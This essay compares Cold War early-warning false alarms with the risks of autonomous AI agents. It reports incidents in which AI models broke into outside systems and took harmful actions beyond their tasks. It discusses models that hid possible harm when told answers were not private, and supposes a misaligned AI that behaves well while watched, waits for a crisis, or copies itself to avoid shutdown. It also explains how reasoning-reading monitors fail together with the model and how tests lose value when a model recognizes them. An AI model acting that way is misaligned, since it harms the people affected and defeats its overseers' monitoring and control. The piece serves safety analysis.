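The telephone lines that went dead in 1961 had looked independent, but a single fault cut them all. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught the 2026 incidents. One kind of monitor reads a model's written reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, after reading the model's reasoning, the monitor concluded, like the model, that the environment was simulated.

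Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one run out of 100, and a monitor misses one such mistake in 100. If the two fail independently, a mistake gets through in one run out of 10,000. If the reasoning that misled the model also misleads the monitor half the time, a mistake gets through in one run out of 200, which is 50 times as often.

Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior in tests, and the filters that block hacking in one of its released models would have stopped all three main incidents. This strong similarity to the Cold War supports giving monitors some evidence that does not pass through the model's own account, just as SAC had direct sensor data in 1979. Adding more monitors of the same kind would help less, and Maas and colleagues warn that extra automation can even increase the risk by making a system more complex and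 harder to understand.

### Acting instead of reporting

An AI agent can do damage directly, whereas a faulty warning computer could only show false numbers on a screen, which hurt no one unless people acted on them. Scharre argues that the harm an autonomous system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long people take to correct it. NORAD's officers usually recognized errors within minutes, while the Claude runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

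The good Cold War record of catching false alarms is therefore little comfort about agents that can act freely. But developers can choose how much freedom to give an agent. An agent that has to wait for approval before every risky step is more like a warning system, though the person approving the steps needs enough evidence to judge them.

A false report of missiles also has a deadline. At Moorestown in 1962, the predicted time of impact passed and nothing exploded. Misalignment has no such deadline, because a system can behave acceptably for months before a situation reveals the problem. Harm can also go unnoticed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. Waiting a few minutes exposed many false alarms, but it is less likely to expose a misaligned AI. Slower harm does leave more time to investigate,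 as long as someone is looking for it.

Petrov's report gave his superiors a reason to do nothing, which was the safe choice if the alarm was false. But an AI agent that is already running will continue if people do nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an off-switch shared by countries including the United States, Britain and China. They also advise against using AI in critical infrastructure or anywhere else that shutting it down would cause severe losses.

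An off-switch creates a risk of false alarms about the AI itself. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Closer review of these found the four known incidents, seven runs in total, and nothing else as serious. A rule that stopped a model at every such sign would have interrupted more than a million runs for each harmful one. A company can tolerate some interruptions, but a military that relied on AI for air defense might hesitate to switch it off in a crisis, when a mistake would also do the most harm.

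### A fault with aims

A sufficiently capable misaligned AI might hide its fault and wait for a better moment to act, which NORAD's failing chip could not do in 1980. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that oil spills and nuclear contamination are hard to clean up but do not resist the effort. They fear that an AI with its own aims might behave well while watched and copy itself in case someone shuts it down.

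A misaligned AI system that chose when to act could change how often failures coincide with crises. If a fault happens at a random time in a decade that contains one 30-day crisis, the chance that it falls within the crisis is about 1 in 120. If a misaligned system deliberately waits for the crisis, its failure is certain to fall within it. The rarity of serious false alarms during Cold War crises would then be no guide to the danger from AI.

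The 2026 incidents provide little support for the fear that AI might have hostile aims. The closest thing to concealment came in later questioning, when Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of its answers if told they were private and 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic does not consider the effect large. The models in these incidents behaved more like someone recklessly determined to finish a task than like an enemy waiting for an opportunity. In theory, the possibility of hostile aims is the most important difference from the Cold War, but the incidents are much stronger evidence of the danger of recklessness.

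### Few weapons, many copies

Only a handful of governments have nuclear weapons, and a warhead cannot copy itself. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. If each operator of a technology had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident that year would be about 1 in 500 with two operators and about 1 in 20 with 50.

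This difference gives more reason to expect accidents and less reason to pursue treaties that depend on a few governments controlling everything. Not every accident would be as dangerous as a nuclear one, because most operators do not control anything comparable to a missile force. Maas and colleagues also note that the most advanced systems need large amounts of computing hardware and expert knowledge, which could slow the spread of many types of military AI.

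### Testing a system that may recognize the test

Nobody could repeat the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 during a worse crisis to see whether officers would still have rejected them. Researchers can do something like this with an AI model. Anthropic re-ran its models from the middle of an incident, changing one piece of evidence at a time and counting the outcomes. In an exercise it built to recreate parts of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. AI has an advantage over Cold War warning systems here, because developers can look for a failure under many conditions before it matters.

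AI could also help people check an alarm. Scharre suggested to 80,000 Hours that officers could ask a program to make the best case that a warning is false, by looking for a training tape, a research rocket or a malfunction. This resembles the crystal-ball exercise for naval officers, except that a machine supplies the alternatives. A program trained to argue that every alarm is false would do the same during a real attack, so officers should give weight only to explanations they can check. A fresh copy of a model might also help, since separate copies of Mythos 5 recognized most of the evidence that the original had dismissed.

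Scharre doubts that a machine could reliably replace Petrov's judgment. When the interviewer objected that language models can reason about context and stakes, Scharre accepted that one might have reached Petrov's conclusion. But it is hard to know how often it would, because nobody has examples of a real surprise attack to test it on.

Testing also becomes less informative if a model suspects it is being tested and changes its behavior. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the problem to Volkswagen's engine software, which lowered emissions only under laboratory test conditions. Suppose a model suspects a test 95 percent of the time and changes its behavior whenever it does. Only 50 of 1,000 tests would then show how it behaves in ordinary use. If it did nothing harmful in those 50, its true rate of harmful behavior could still be as high as about 6 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if all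 1,000 tests had been informative.

During a test, a model might look safer than it is if it behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching, or more dangerous than it is if it does harm because it thinks that nothing around it is real. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the 30 percent figure to predict what these models would do on the real internet.
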